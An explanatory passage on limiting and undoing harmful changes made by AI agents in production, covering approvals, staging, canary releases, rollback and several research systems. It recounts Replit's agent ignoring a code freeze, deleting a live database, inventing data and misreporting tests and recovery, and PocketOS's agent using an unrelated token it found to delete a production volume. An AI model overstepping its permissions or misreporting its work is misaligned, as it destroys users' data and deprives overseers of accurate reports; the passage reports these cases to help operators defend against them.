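The delay is small. Santos-Grueiro's program added 0.17–0.63 milliseconds to the decision to admit a change, and less than 1 millisecond on average to a complete request that took 47–57 milliseconds. The baseline was a simpler program that made the same checks, so an operator starting with no checks would see a longer delay, perhaps tens of milliseconds. Tong and colleagues' unoptimised prototype added about 3.9 seconds, mostly by repeating checks and writing each step to disk. A customer would notice that delay in a chat, but it would hardly matter for a refund that takes days to reach her card.

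The bigger drawback of tying permissions to exact values is that they can block harmless changes. Tong and colleagues gave agents single-use permissions that named exact values, then tested them on ordinary office, travel and banking tasks. One model completed 20 of 48 tasks, down from 41, and another completed 25, down from 42. In most of the failures that the permissions seemed to cause, the agent picked an approved tool but filled in different values from those expected.

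The experiment exaggerates the problem for customer service, because the permissions came from the benchmark's reference answers, before the agent had proposed anything. An employee reviewing a refund sees the call the agent has already written, so an honest agent has no reason to alter it. In a separate run, Tong and colleagues let each permission cover a wider range of values and be used up to three times. One model completed 22 tasks, up from 12 with strict permissions in the same run, and the other completed 26, up from 17. Looser permissions may suit a calendar entry, but for a refund they could mean paying three times.

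Tying an approval to too many facts also causes needless refusals. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, an approval depended on the version of the whole ticket, so editing a field the agent had never read invalidated it. When an agent asked for two changes together, the first changed the ticket's version, so the service refused the second. When 16 requests competed for one record, only one succeeded. In nine harmless cases on three test systems, approvals tied to the relevant facts let every change through, while approvals tied to a service-wide counter blocked all nine.

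The refund approval should therefore depend on the order's refund history, the replacement status and the card, but not on the subscriber's delivery address. Choosing those facts takes judgment, and leaving one out is worse than including one too many. If nobody lists "no replacement sent" as a premise, every check will pass and the service will refund a kit that the company has already replaced. The system described in *CONTINUITY* (2026) rechecks revocation and earlier use at the final step, but when Santos-Grueiro tested it, an action permitted at ticket version 7 still ran at version 8.

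### Bad approvals and side doors

All these systems enforce a decision made outside them. Santos-Grueiro verified the design's main guarantees with a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the proofs assume that the services supplying evidence are honest and that the policy lists every relevant fact. An employee who approves false claims for a friend will produce complete and current justifications for them. In one of He and Yu's tests, a deliberately lax policy approved a harmful action, and KedgeFlow carried it out exactly as approved.

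Duplicate approvals can cause a similar problem. If two employees each approve a $40 refund for the same damaged kit, KedgeFlow treats them as two allowances and pays both. A premise that the company hasn't yet refunded the order would block the second payment, provided the refund service checks the premise and records the payment in a single step.

A request that takes another route avoids these checks, as the unauthorised release at Cline avoided the maintainers' approval. He and Yu tried three ways of reaching their mock target directly, and all three failed, but they note that operators have to find and restrict every other route themselves. For refunds, those routes include old scripts with a stored payment key and any employee login that can issue refunds on the payment company's website.

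## How can a change be tested before it reaches every customer?

A chart repair may still break other subscribers' charts if nobody has run it on their data, even if an employee approved it and the release service published exactly the version she approved. To find such faults before release, testers need somewhere other than the live system to run the change. In July 2025, a well-known deletion happened on a platform that had no separate test environment.

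### The deletion at Replit

Replit's customers build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. One of them was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes his experience, based on his public posts. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up faults with invented data and false reports, including one about a test. Then he found that it had deleted his live database. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* says he lost 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

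Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without his permission. SaaStr says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters, though The Register connects those warnings with a different complaint, that the agent had created a 4,000-record database of fictional people. The freeze was only text in a conversation, and the agent could still write to the database.

Whatever prompted the deletion, it was possible because the app used a single database for both development and live use. SaaStr accepts some blame for never imagining that arrangement. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, but a model's later account of its own action is weak evidence of the cause.

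The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. But the rollback worked, and he got his data back. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* mentions an earlier apology email that the agent wrote at Lemkin's request, which he said contained lies or half-truths. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it. An operator should check the backup system itself.

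On 20 July, Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a platform. He said the agent broke the new freeze seconds later.

Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. In a post reproduced by NDTV (2025), he wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He also promised a refund and a postmortem.

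### What Replit changed

Masad's first remedy was to separate the development and production databases automatically, and Replit started rolling this out that weekend. Replit's *Development and production* now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. Since Replit's *February 13, 2026* (2026) release, the agent has been able to read production data through a read-only copy. Blocking the agent from modifying the production database would have prevented Lemkin's loss even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

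Replit's older system didn't have this separation. Copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion. The restriction applies to the production database that Replit manages. If an app uses an outside database instead, its owner has to check that the agent can't write to it.

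If the agent has removed a column from the development database, the owner also removes it from the live one by publishing the app. Replit flags changes that could lose data, offers a test on a converted copy of production, and waits for the owner's approval. If a column has been renamed, Replit drops its data unless the owner confirms that only the name changed.

The second remedy was a planning mode, which Replit (2025) announced that September. Replit's current documentation of it is inconsistent. *Plan mode* describes a switch that lets customers ask questions without changing code or data, but *Plan vs Build mode* says they can ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and should say explicitly if they don't want the agent to carry it out. A plain-language request is the kind of control that failed in July 2025, though the agent can now do less damage by ignoring it.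 SaaStr had already objected that a planning mode wouldn't truly enforce a freeze. To enforce one, the platform has to remove the agent's write permission.

Replit also improved its restore points, called checkpoints, which save the project's files, the conversation with the agent and the contents of the connected database. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, going back to a checkpoint leaves the database unchanged by default and never automatically restores production data, which takes a separate operation.

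Replit's newest features give the agent more freedom again. Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a Monitoring Agent, introduced in October, that investigates faults in a live app and attempts repairs. An optional experimental setting publishes the repairs automatically once the agent has validated them. Replit's *After you publish* explains that a new version replaces the old one in a single step, so an automatic repair will reach every visitor as soon as they load the page, unless the customer has built a gradual release into the app. Replit chose a more cautious design for companies' own code. Its Cloud Agents test a change, open a pull request with screenshots and video, and leave the decision to engineers.

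### Following the chart repair

Suppose the water-testing company has 60,000 subscribers. The dates under the chart overlap on narrow phones, and one subscriber has complained. The agent rewrites the code that spaces out the readings. The new code works only if every reading is a number, but the laboratory records some results as "below 1". Sixty subscribers, not including the one who complained, have such a result, and their charts will fail to load.

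The first check is a *dry run*, in which the system shows what a change would do without making it. This is more useful for changes to data than for changes to code, because a pull request already shows the exact difference in the code, perhaps 14 lines in one file. If the agent proposed to replace every "below 1" with a zero, the dry run could report how many rows that would overwrite and show some of them. It can't show what other software will do with the new values. An engineer reading the 14 lines might notice the assumption about numbers, but only if she knows how the laboratory writes its results.

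Next, the company runs the new code in a *preview copy*, a temporary version of the website at a private address. The subscriber can open it on the phone that had the problem. Gumroad's seller found a mistake in his repaired chart only after it had gone live, and he could have caught it earlier in a preview. A preview needs its own restrictions. Replit warns that the development links people share open live servers, "not isolated read-only previews", and tells customers to check what the server exposes. The water-testing company should show the subscriber only her own readings, and disconnect the preview from the live email and payment services so that a test can't send a real refund.

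The preview also needs realistic data. Invented test subscribers probably have tidy numerical readings, which would hide the fault. The preview can instead read from and write to a *database branch*, a copy of the real records that it can change without affecting the originals. According to Neon, whose database technology Replit has used, a branch can be ready immediately because the software starts it from a marked moment in the database's history and doesn't have to copy all the data first.

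On a branch, the company could draw all 60,000 charts with the new code and list the ones that fail. The list would contain exactly the charts of the 60 subscribers with a "below 1" result, none of whom would have seen a broken chart. This works well for charts because drawing them has no outside effects. But the branch contains customers' real readings, so it needs the same privacy protection as production.

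*Automated tests* run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are quick enough to repeat after every edit, and they can catch an old fault that returns after people have forgotten it. They cover only the cases somebody has thought of. If the same agent writes the code and the tests, both may rely on the same wrong assumption, such as that every reading is a number, and the tests will then miss the fault.

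Lemkin's experience suggests two more precautions. His agent misreported a test, so reviewers should take results from the system that ran the tests rather than from the agent's summary. He also found that Replit couldn't guarantee that running a test wouldn't delete a database, so tests have to run somewhere with no connection to production.

Suppose the company skipped the full run on the branch, and the repair passed everything else. An engineer approves it and deploys it behind a *feature flag*, a setting that turns a piece of code on or off for chosen users. The new code is now on the live servers, but every subscriber still gets the old chart. If something goes wrong later, the company can switch the flag off without deploying again. The customer-facing agent shouldn't be able to change the flag, since that would let it release its own repair to everyone.

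The company first turns the flag on only for the subscriber who complained, and she checks the chart on her phone with her live account. If the repair has a problem that the preview didn't show, it affects only her, and she is expecting it. But she can't discover the fault, because she has no "below 1" result.

Next, the company runs a *canary release*, giving a small share of subscribers the new chart and comparing their error rate with everyone else's. If the measurements stay normal, it widens the share in steps, say from 1% to 10% to 50%, until every subscriber has the new chart. Finally, an engineer removes the flag and the old code so that nobody has to maintain two charts.

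### How many requests a canary needs

If a fault affects each request independently with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n requests work. For a fault that hits 1 request in 1,000, p is 0.001:

| Requests in the canary | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 300 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
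| 5,000 | 99% |

An engineer who declares the repair safe if the first 300 requests succeed will therefore miss such a fault about three times in four. If subscribers open 10,000 charts a day, a 1% canary handles 100 of them, so it needs three days to reach 300 requests and 50 days to reach 5,000. A 10% canary reaches 5,000 in five days. With either canary, an average of five customer requests will fail by the time it reaches 5,000. A full release without a canary would cause the same number of failures by midday, on average.

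The company may also see errors without recognising that the change caused them. Suppose 2 chart requests in 1,000 already fail because of poor phone connections. Over 5,000 requests, the company should expect about 10 errors with the old chart and 15 with the new one. But the old chart would produce 15 or more by chance roughly one time in twelve, so the total alone is weak evidence that the new chart is faulty. Grouping errors by cause helps, because a message about a reading that isn't a number would be new.

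The formula is too optimistic for this fault because the fault doesn't occur at random. It affects the same 60 subscribers every time and no one else. A canary of 600 randomly chosen subscribers has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. If it includes none, it won't reveal the fault even if it runs for a year. A 10% canary has a 99.8% chance of including at least one. The company could also deliberately add subscribers with unusual records, which would be better than relying on random selection.

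For some faults, p is zero throughout the canary, so no number of requests during it will reveal them. The code may fail only at the end of the year or after somebody changes a certain setting. A slow database query may cause no trouble with 600 subscribers but bring the site down with 60,000.

Other faults are visible to everyone but don't show up in any measurement. If the new chart labels micrograms as milligrams, it loads normally but shows the wrong result. The company would find out only from a subscriber who knew what her water should contain, or from a test that compared the displayed results with the laboratory's.

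### Two outages that began with a setting

Companies often test code thoroughly but let settings go live everywhere at once, since changing a setting doesn't feel like changing the product. Two large outages, neither involving an AI agent, show why that is unsafe.

Fastly keeps copies of its customers' websites on servers around the world so that pages load quickly. On 8 June 2021, 85% of its network began returning errors. Fastly's *Summary of June 8 outage* (2021) traces the failure to a bug in software that the company began deploying on 12 May. Only a particular customer configuration could trigger the bug, under particular circumstances, and a customer met those conditions on 8 June by making a valid change to its own settings.

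Fastly's monitoring detected the problem within a minute. Engineers took about 40 minutes to identify the customer's configuration and switch it off, and 95% of the network was working normally within 49 minutes of the start.

The customer was entitled to make the change, so a perfect identity check would have allowed it. Even a long canary test of the new software would have passed, because the software ran for almost four weeks before the customer's new setting triggered the failure. Fastly could have caught the problem with a much smaller outage if it had sent that setting to a few servers first and checked that they stayed healthy before sending it to the rest.

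Google Cloud's failure of 12 June 2025 followed a similar course. According to Google's incident report, engineers added a feature on 29 May to Service Control, a program that checks whether requests to Google's cloud services are authorised and within quota. They released the code one region at a time, as a geographic canary. But the faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy data, and no such data existed during the release.

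On 12 June, somebody inserted a policy change with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region that read it. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and disabled the faulty part everywhere about half an hour later. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in some of the larger regions, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on.

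Google concluded that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging. It promised to put flags on changes to its critical programs and to spread globally copied data in stages, with time to notice problems. The second promise matters more for an operator whose customers or agents can change settings, because releasing the code carefully had not protected Google from data that arrived everywhere at once.

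The water-testing company has settings like this too. The lead level at which the chart turns red might be a number in a table that can be changed without new code. If somebody enters 0.5 instead of 5, thousands of subscribers may see their water wrongly marked as unsafe. Before anyone saves the number, a dry run could count the charts that would change colour. The settings service could also reject blank or implausible values and apply an accepted value to 1% of subscribers first.

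A new version of the tool that changes delivery addresses needs a canary release, though an individual address change doesn't, because it affects only one person. The company might let the agent use the new version in 1% of address conversations and compare complaints and handoffs with the rest. A new model or a rewritten set of instructions needs the same test, because either can alter thousands of small changes without any one of them looking unusual.

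### More freedom in staging than in production

If mistakes in staging don't reach customers, an agent can have more freedom there. Podala Narasimha proposes rules of this kind for agents that manage servers, sorting tools by what they do and then varying the agent's autonomy by environment:

| Type of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading a log | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
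| Propose, such as opening a pull request or preparing a dry run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges |
| Act, meaning change something directly | Automatic | Notify a person | Wait for approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting | Wait for approval | Wait for approval | Refuse |

The agent could write and preview the chart repair without interrupting anyone, and a person would decide whether to merge it. Podala Narasimha suggests pairing every tool that takes an action with one that only proposes it, so that work can continue when an action is refused in production. Replit's current product is close to this for databases. Its agent can edit development data freely but can only read production data, and the owner must approve structural changes.

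The table's rules work only if the environments are really separate, and Lemkin's were not. His agent would still have needed approval to delete anything, but it could have overwritten every record without it, because its session was labeled "development". The operator should therefore decide how much an agent may do without approval by looking at which systems its credentials can reach, and should apply the production rules to any development session that holds a production password.

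Two of the entries also need adjusting for agents that talk to customers. If a person had to approve every direct change in production, the agent couldn't correct an address by itself, so standard changes have to count as approved in advance. Automatic reading should be limited to the records of the subscriber in the conversation, because the agent could reveal another subscriber's data without changing anything.

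Podala Narasimha also concedes that people can't tell from a policy whether a permitted action is wise. Staging partly addresses this by letting them see the consequences of a permitted change before it goes live.

### A request that passes every test

Staging can't catch a change that is technically correct but requested by the wrong person. Suppose a thief asks the agent to replace customer 5521's recovery email. A dry run shows one field changing in one row. On a preview copy, the new address saves, the reset link arrives, and the automated tests pass. As in τ-bench, the final record looks the same whether the customer or a thief made the request.

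A canary could count account thefts as successes, because a stolen account shows up in the measurements as a completed recovery, with no error and no handoff to an employee. Meta's recovery tool sent links to strangers for more than six weeks before the company noticed.

Engineers can test the identity check in staging by creating two test subscribers and trying to make one change the other's account. They should enter a wrong code, supply an address that isn't on file, reuse an expired session, and confirm that the server refuses each attempt. If Meta's account of its fault is right, a test that used a mismatched address and the same code path as the real tool would have found the fault before launch.

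Those tests still rely on the assumption that whoever holds the subscriber's phone is the subscriber, so a thief who has stolen it will pass a check that works as designed. The company can limit the damage by first opening the recovery tool to a small share of subscribers and monitoring, instead of the error rate, how many owners click the cancel link in the notice that their recovery email is about to change.

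## What can be undone after a bad change?

Some bad changes will reach production despite every check and test, and the operator will have to reverse them. In April 2026, a small software company had to recover its whole database after an AI agent deleted it.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder's account of what happened on Friday 24 April. The agent was Cursor, a coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging for PocketOS, and no customer directed it.

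When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage space that holds a database. To do this, it used a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions, and Railway deleted the production volume. The whole process took nine seconds. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

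The volume's backups were lost with it, and the newest copy Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer clients were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

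More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that it keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up any, and that the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from, or how PocketOS combined it with any bookings the firms had entered in the old copy since Saturday.

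Crane writes that every Railway token had full permissions. Railway's Abdelwahab says tokens with narrower permissions existed but admits that Railway didn't make that option obvious.

They agree about the deletion itself. A volume deleted on Railway's website could be restored for 48 hours, but deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that volumes deleted through the API now also stay recoverable for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab says Railway delays the deletion of their backups too. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so this delay would have spared his clients nearly all the trouble, whatever the model did.

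A customer-facing agent should never hold a token that can delete a database. But like the agent at PocketOS, it acts through the interface built for programs. Even if the water-testing company's support staff have an "undo" button on their screens, the agent's tool calls may take effect immediately and permanently. The company has to check that each protection exists in the interface its agent uses.

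### What the company can restore

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. The operator must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever does the restoring must already have permission to write that state back. And nobody outside may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, which fit the water-testing company like this:

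| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing changed | The agent looks up an order |
| R1 | Writing the old state back | A wrong delivery address, found before the kit ships |
| R2 | A further action at a known cost | The kit has gone to the wrong house, so the company sends another |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | A thief has replaced the recovery email |
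| R4 | Recovery is impossible | The agent has sent a subscriber's results to a stranger |

The same tool call can change class with time, as a wrong address does when the kit ships.

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 real tools. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in R4. But when Sufi re-rated 148 of the labels with AI help, only 75 matched the original ratings, and most of the others were higher. An operator should therefore classify its own tools, using what it knows about its backups and customers, rather than rely on a published list.

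**Code** is usually the easiest thing to restore, because the company still has the old version and can deploy it again. But restoring the old code doesn't repair data the new code wrote. If the new chart had saved every "below 1" as a zero, the zeros would still be in the database after the old chart came back. Undo commands can also reverse the wrong change. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the agent saved a bad code change, and then a colleague saved another change. The command to undo the latest change removed the colleague's work from the branch and left the agent's in place.

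For **stored data**, the company can keep a history of old values. It can also use *delayed deletion*, hiding a record for a while before destroying it, as Railway now does. If both fail, *point-in-time restore* uses a backup and a log of later changes to rebuild the database as it stood at a chosen moment.

The structure of a database is harder to restore. Adding back a deleted column produces only empty entries. Undoing an addition can also lose data. Waghmare and Sufi created a table, let another user add a row, and then undid the change by deleting the table. The database looked exactly as it had at the start, but the user's row was gone. A safer way to remove a column is to stop the software from using it, then wait a few weeks before deleting it.

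**Effects outside the company** include payments, emails and disclosed information. The company can't reverse these by changing its own records, because someone else already has the money or has read the information. It can only take a compensating action, such as asking for the money back or sending a correction. After a disclosure, it can do little more than warn the person whose data was disclosed.

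### Sagas

Database researchers worked out how to organise compensating actions long before AI agents existed. A *transaction* is a group of database changes that takes effect completely or not at all. While it runs, it can block other work from using the same records, so a transaction that lasts for hours can cause long delays. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, called a *saga*, so that other work can use the records between steps.

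If the steps are T1 to Tn, and C1 is the action that compensates for T1, the system guarantees one of two outcomes:

T1, T2, …, Tn

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Either every step succeeds, or the system stops after step j and compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

Suppose a subscriber wants a replacement kit by express delivery. The agent reserves a kit (T1), charges her $5 (T2) and tries to book a courier (T3). No courier will take the parcel, so the system refunds the $5 (C2) and returns the kit to stock (C1). The saga has left the company's accounts in order, but her bank statement now shows a charge and a refund, and the website may have shown kits as out of stock to another subscriber in the meantime.

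The last step should be the email telling the customer that the kit is on its way, because the system can't unsend it. A compensating action can also fail, for example if the payment company is offline, so the system needs to retry it safely or pass the case to an employee.

### Two hundred wrong addresses

A saga helps when a step fails and the software notices. It doesn't help when every step succeeds and the result is wrong. Suppose the water-testing company releases a faulty version of its address tool:

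- **10:00.** A subscriber asks the agent to deliver to her building's new entrance. The tool changes the address of all 200 subscribers in her postcode.
- **12:00.** The warehouse ships 18 kits to the wrong address.
- **14:00.** An employee finds the fault and switches the tool off.

Between 10:00 and 14:00, the database also recorded 9,000 good changes, including laboratory results, payments, new subscriptions and 12 corrections from those of the 200 people who noticed that their address was wrong.

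Restoring the whole database to 9:59 would repair the 200 addresses but erase the 9,000 good changes. Some of the losses would cause new errors. The database would no longer show refunds that the payment company had already sent, so the agent might send them again. People who had subscribed at 11:00 would keep paying for accounts that no longer existed, as some of PocketOS's clients did.

The company needs a *selective reversal*, which puts back only what the faulty tool changed. For customer 5521, the instruction to the database might be:

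`UPDATE subscribers SET address = '14 Alder Street', address_version = 9 WHERE id = 5521 AND address_version = 8`

The faulty tool's edit created version 8 of the address. If the subscriber has corrected her address since then, the record is already at version 9 and the undo instruction does nothing. Comparing the text of the addresses would be less safe, because one of the 200 subscribers might want the new entrance and have saved it again, and the instruction would then undo her choice.

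The instruction restores 188 addresses and leaves the 12 corrected ones unchanged. The company then sends second kits to the 18 people whose parcels have gone astray, and an employee changes the address that the first subscriber asked about.

Waghmare and Sufi tried a similar conditional update on a small test database. It restored the old value, kept later edits to other rows, and changed nothing if somebody had edited the same row since. When they restored whole text files from a saved copy, they lost the later edits in all eight cases that had them. The tests were small and simple, and nobody edited anything during the reversal, but they show the difference between the two methods.

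None of this is possible unless the company recorded the right things at 10:00:

| Log entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Conversation, tool call and tool version | Finding every change the fault caused |
| Time and order of each change | Separating earlier changes from later ones |
| Record and field | Restoring the address without touching the phone number |
| Old value and new value | Knowing what to put back |
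| Version number after the change | Detecting later edits |
| Labels, emails and payments that followed | Finding what needs a compensating action |

*SAFEFLOW* (2025), a design for more reliable agents, gives each action an ID, a time, a source, a destination and a status. It also records which actions depend on which, so that a failure triggers a rollback only where needed. An engineer could use these records to find the 200 accounts and the 18 parcels, but she would still need the old addresses.

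If the log doesn't contain the old addresses, the company can recover them with a point-in-time restore. It restores the 9:59 database as a separate copy and reads the 200 addresses from it while production keeps running. This is slower than using the log, and the company still has to know which 200 accounts to look up.

### Systems that give agents an undo

Researchers have built several systems that reverse or delay agents' actions, but these are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that store information over long periods, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Rollback of effects outside the system was even rarer.

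Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early design in *GoEX*. They argued that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than the code that will perform it, so an agent could act first and let its user check afterwards. This requires a way to undo each action or, where that is impossible, to limit the harm. In one version, a language model writes a call to reverse the action, and the system records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues concede that this gives no guarantee and describe their philosophy as letting the model be wrong "at most once", but even one error is too many when the action is a customer's refund.

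The other version leaves the database transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. This makes the undo reliable, but it brings back the long transactions that sagas were meant to avoid. It also gives the final decision to the user, who in customer service may be the person trying to cheat.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a set of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. It records its actions and can reverse them, starting with the most recent. Before and after each attempted repair, it calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score has risen, an undo agent restores the earlier state. STRATUS blocks actions that cannot be undone, or replaces them with ones that can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. On two sets of test problems, it fixed at least 1.5 times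 as many faults as earlier agents, partly because it could undo one repair and try another.

Refusing actions that have no undo is a good rule for any agent. The rest of STRATUS's design suits customer service less well. Two hundred wrong addresses would not raise its severity score, because every machine would still be healthy. STRATUS also lets only one agent make changes at a time, which would hardly be practical for a company that takes in 9,000 changes in four hours.

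Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, concentrate on what can't be reversed. Atomix lets an agent make reversible changes immediately and compensates for them if the job fails. It holds back emails and transfers until the whole job is ready to finish, and meanwhile tells the agent that they are in a queue. In one experiment, agents started to send 500 emails in jobs that later failed or were cancelled. The number that went out anyway depended on the method:

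| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Two other methods also let none through but needed more code for each tool. In all the ordinary setups, the 500 emails that should have gone out did.

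Mohammadi and colleagues also ran the τ-bench shop tasks with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. GPT-4.1 completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind when it used Atomix, 16 when it restored a saved state, and at most two with the other methods. The last row of the table shows how much Atomix depends on its labels, which a programmer has to get right for each tool. Atomix also has no way to check whether an email should be sent at all, so if the agent chooses the wrong customer and nothing fails, Atomix will still send the email.

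*POLAR* (2026) describes a check that runs before an agent acts and determines whether the action can be undone. The tested version doesn't simulate the full state that would follow the action, so it could miss a side effect that nobody had listed.

Other systems restore the agent's own memory. *ChronoMem* (2026) lets a user return an agent's long-term memory to an earlier version, but doesn't undo effects on other services. Careless use could make things worse, since an agent whose memory is restored to its 9:59 version no longer knows that it sent a refund at 10:00. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment, and keeps a record of earlier attempts. Restoring an agent doesn't reverse a refund, so a similar record of refunds would have to come from the payment company.

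Agents aren't yet good at cleaning up by themselves. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same tasks twice, once normally and once with a fault in which the change succeeded but the confirmation got lost. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks normally. With the fault, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Letting the software retry produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of trials. Adding a log on the agent's side reduced that only to 51.7%, because the log couldn't show whether the other service had acted. The main experiment used two small Llama models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the best agents of December 2026 would perform, although the gap also appeared in tests of commercial models.

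Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found only one study of agent applications in production. However, companies were using the methods that don't rely on an agent's judgment, such as delayed deletion and conditional updates, long before they had agents.

### When a rollback counts as a safeguard

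Operators would do well to test whether they can undo an agent's mistakes before giving it more freedom on that basis. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites a newspaper's estimate that hundreds of days of work had gone.

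The newspaper, *Aftonbladet*, blamed an AI agent that the production company had given access to its server. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, thought TV4's first denial left room for some AI involvement. A few days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 investigated its own supplier, so the finding isn't independent, but it is better evidence than the first story's anonymous sources.

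The backup should have saved the edit no matter who deleted it, but TV4's programme director said the backup didn't work. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but the show moved to 2027. Neither TV4 nor the press explains why the backup failed. A company can find most such failures in advance by regularly restoring a backup to a separate machine, checking that the data is complete, and timing the restore. This test gives much stronger evidence that a backup works than a message saying last night's backup finished.

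The agent must also be unable to reach the backups. Keeping them under a different login, preferably with a different supplier, means that no credential the agent could find would let it delete both the data and the copy. The change log and the command that ends a delayed deletion early need the same protection, because an agent that could run that command could bypass a 48-hour delay.

Before repairing anything, the company has to stop the damage. Its *stop switch* should cancel the agent's permissions at the services that make changes, because an instruction in the conversation may not work, as Replit's customer discovered. It should also hold queued actions and cancel any links already sent, as Meta did with its reset links. The switch should be narrow enough that staff will use it. If stopping the address tool also stops refunds and password resets, an employee who suspects a problem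 at 13:00 may wait until 14:00 for proof.

Finally, the company has to notice the mistake in time:

time to notice + time to act < undo window

Suppose an agent deletes a subscriber's test history at 18:00 on a Friday, and the company keeps deleted records for 48 hours. If nobody looks until 9:00 on Monday, 63 hours later, the history is gone. The company can keep deleted records for longer or have somebody check at weekends. The window for correcting the 18 misdirected kits was only two hours, and the company can't lengthen it without delaying every parcel, so it would have to notice the mistake sooner. An automatic alert for any conversation that changes more than one account would have gone off at 10:00.

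Some bad changes, like the thefts through Meta's recovery tool, will go unnoticed for longer than any reasonable window for undoing them. Keeping deleted data for many weeks also goes against the wishes of subscribers who asked for deletion because they wanted their data gone. The company should tell them the date when it will be permanently erased.

Undoing a change is also a change to production, so the agent needs to check who is asking. Suppose a subscriber replaces her recovery email because a former partner can read the old inbox. The company notifies the old address and includes a link that cancels the change, so he could regain access to her account with one click. The link should only pause the change until one of them proves ownership in another way or an employee decides.
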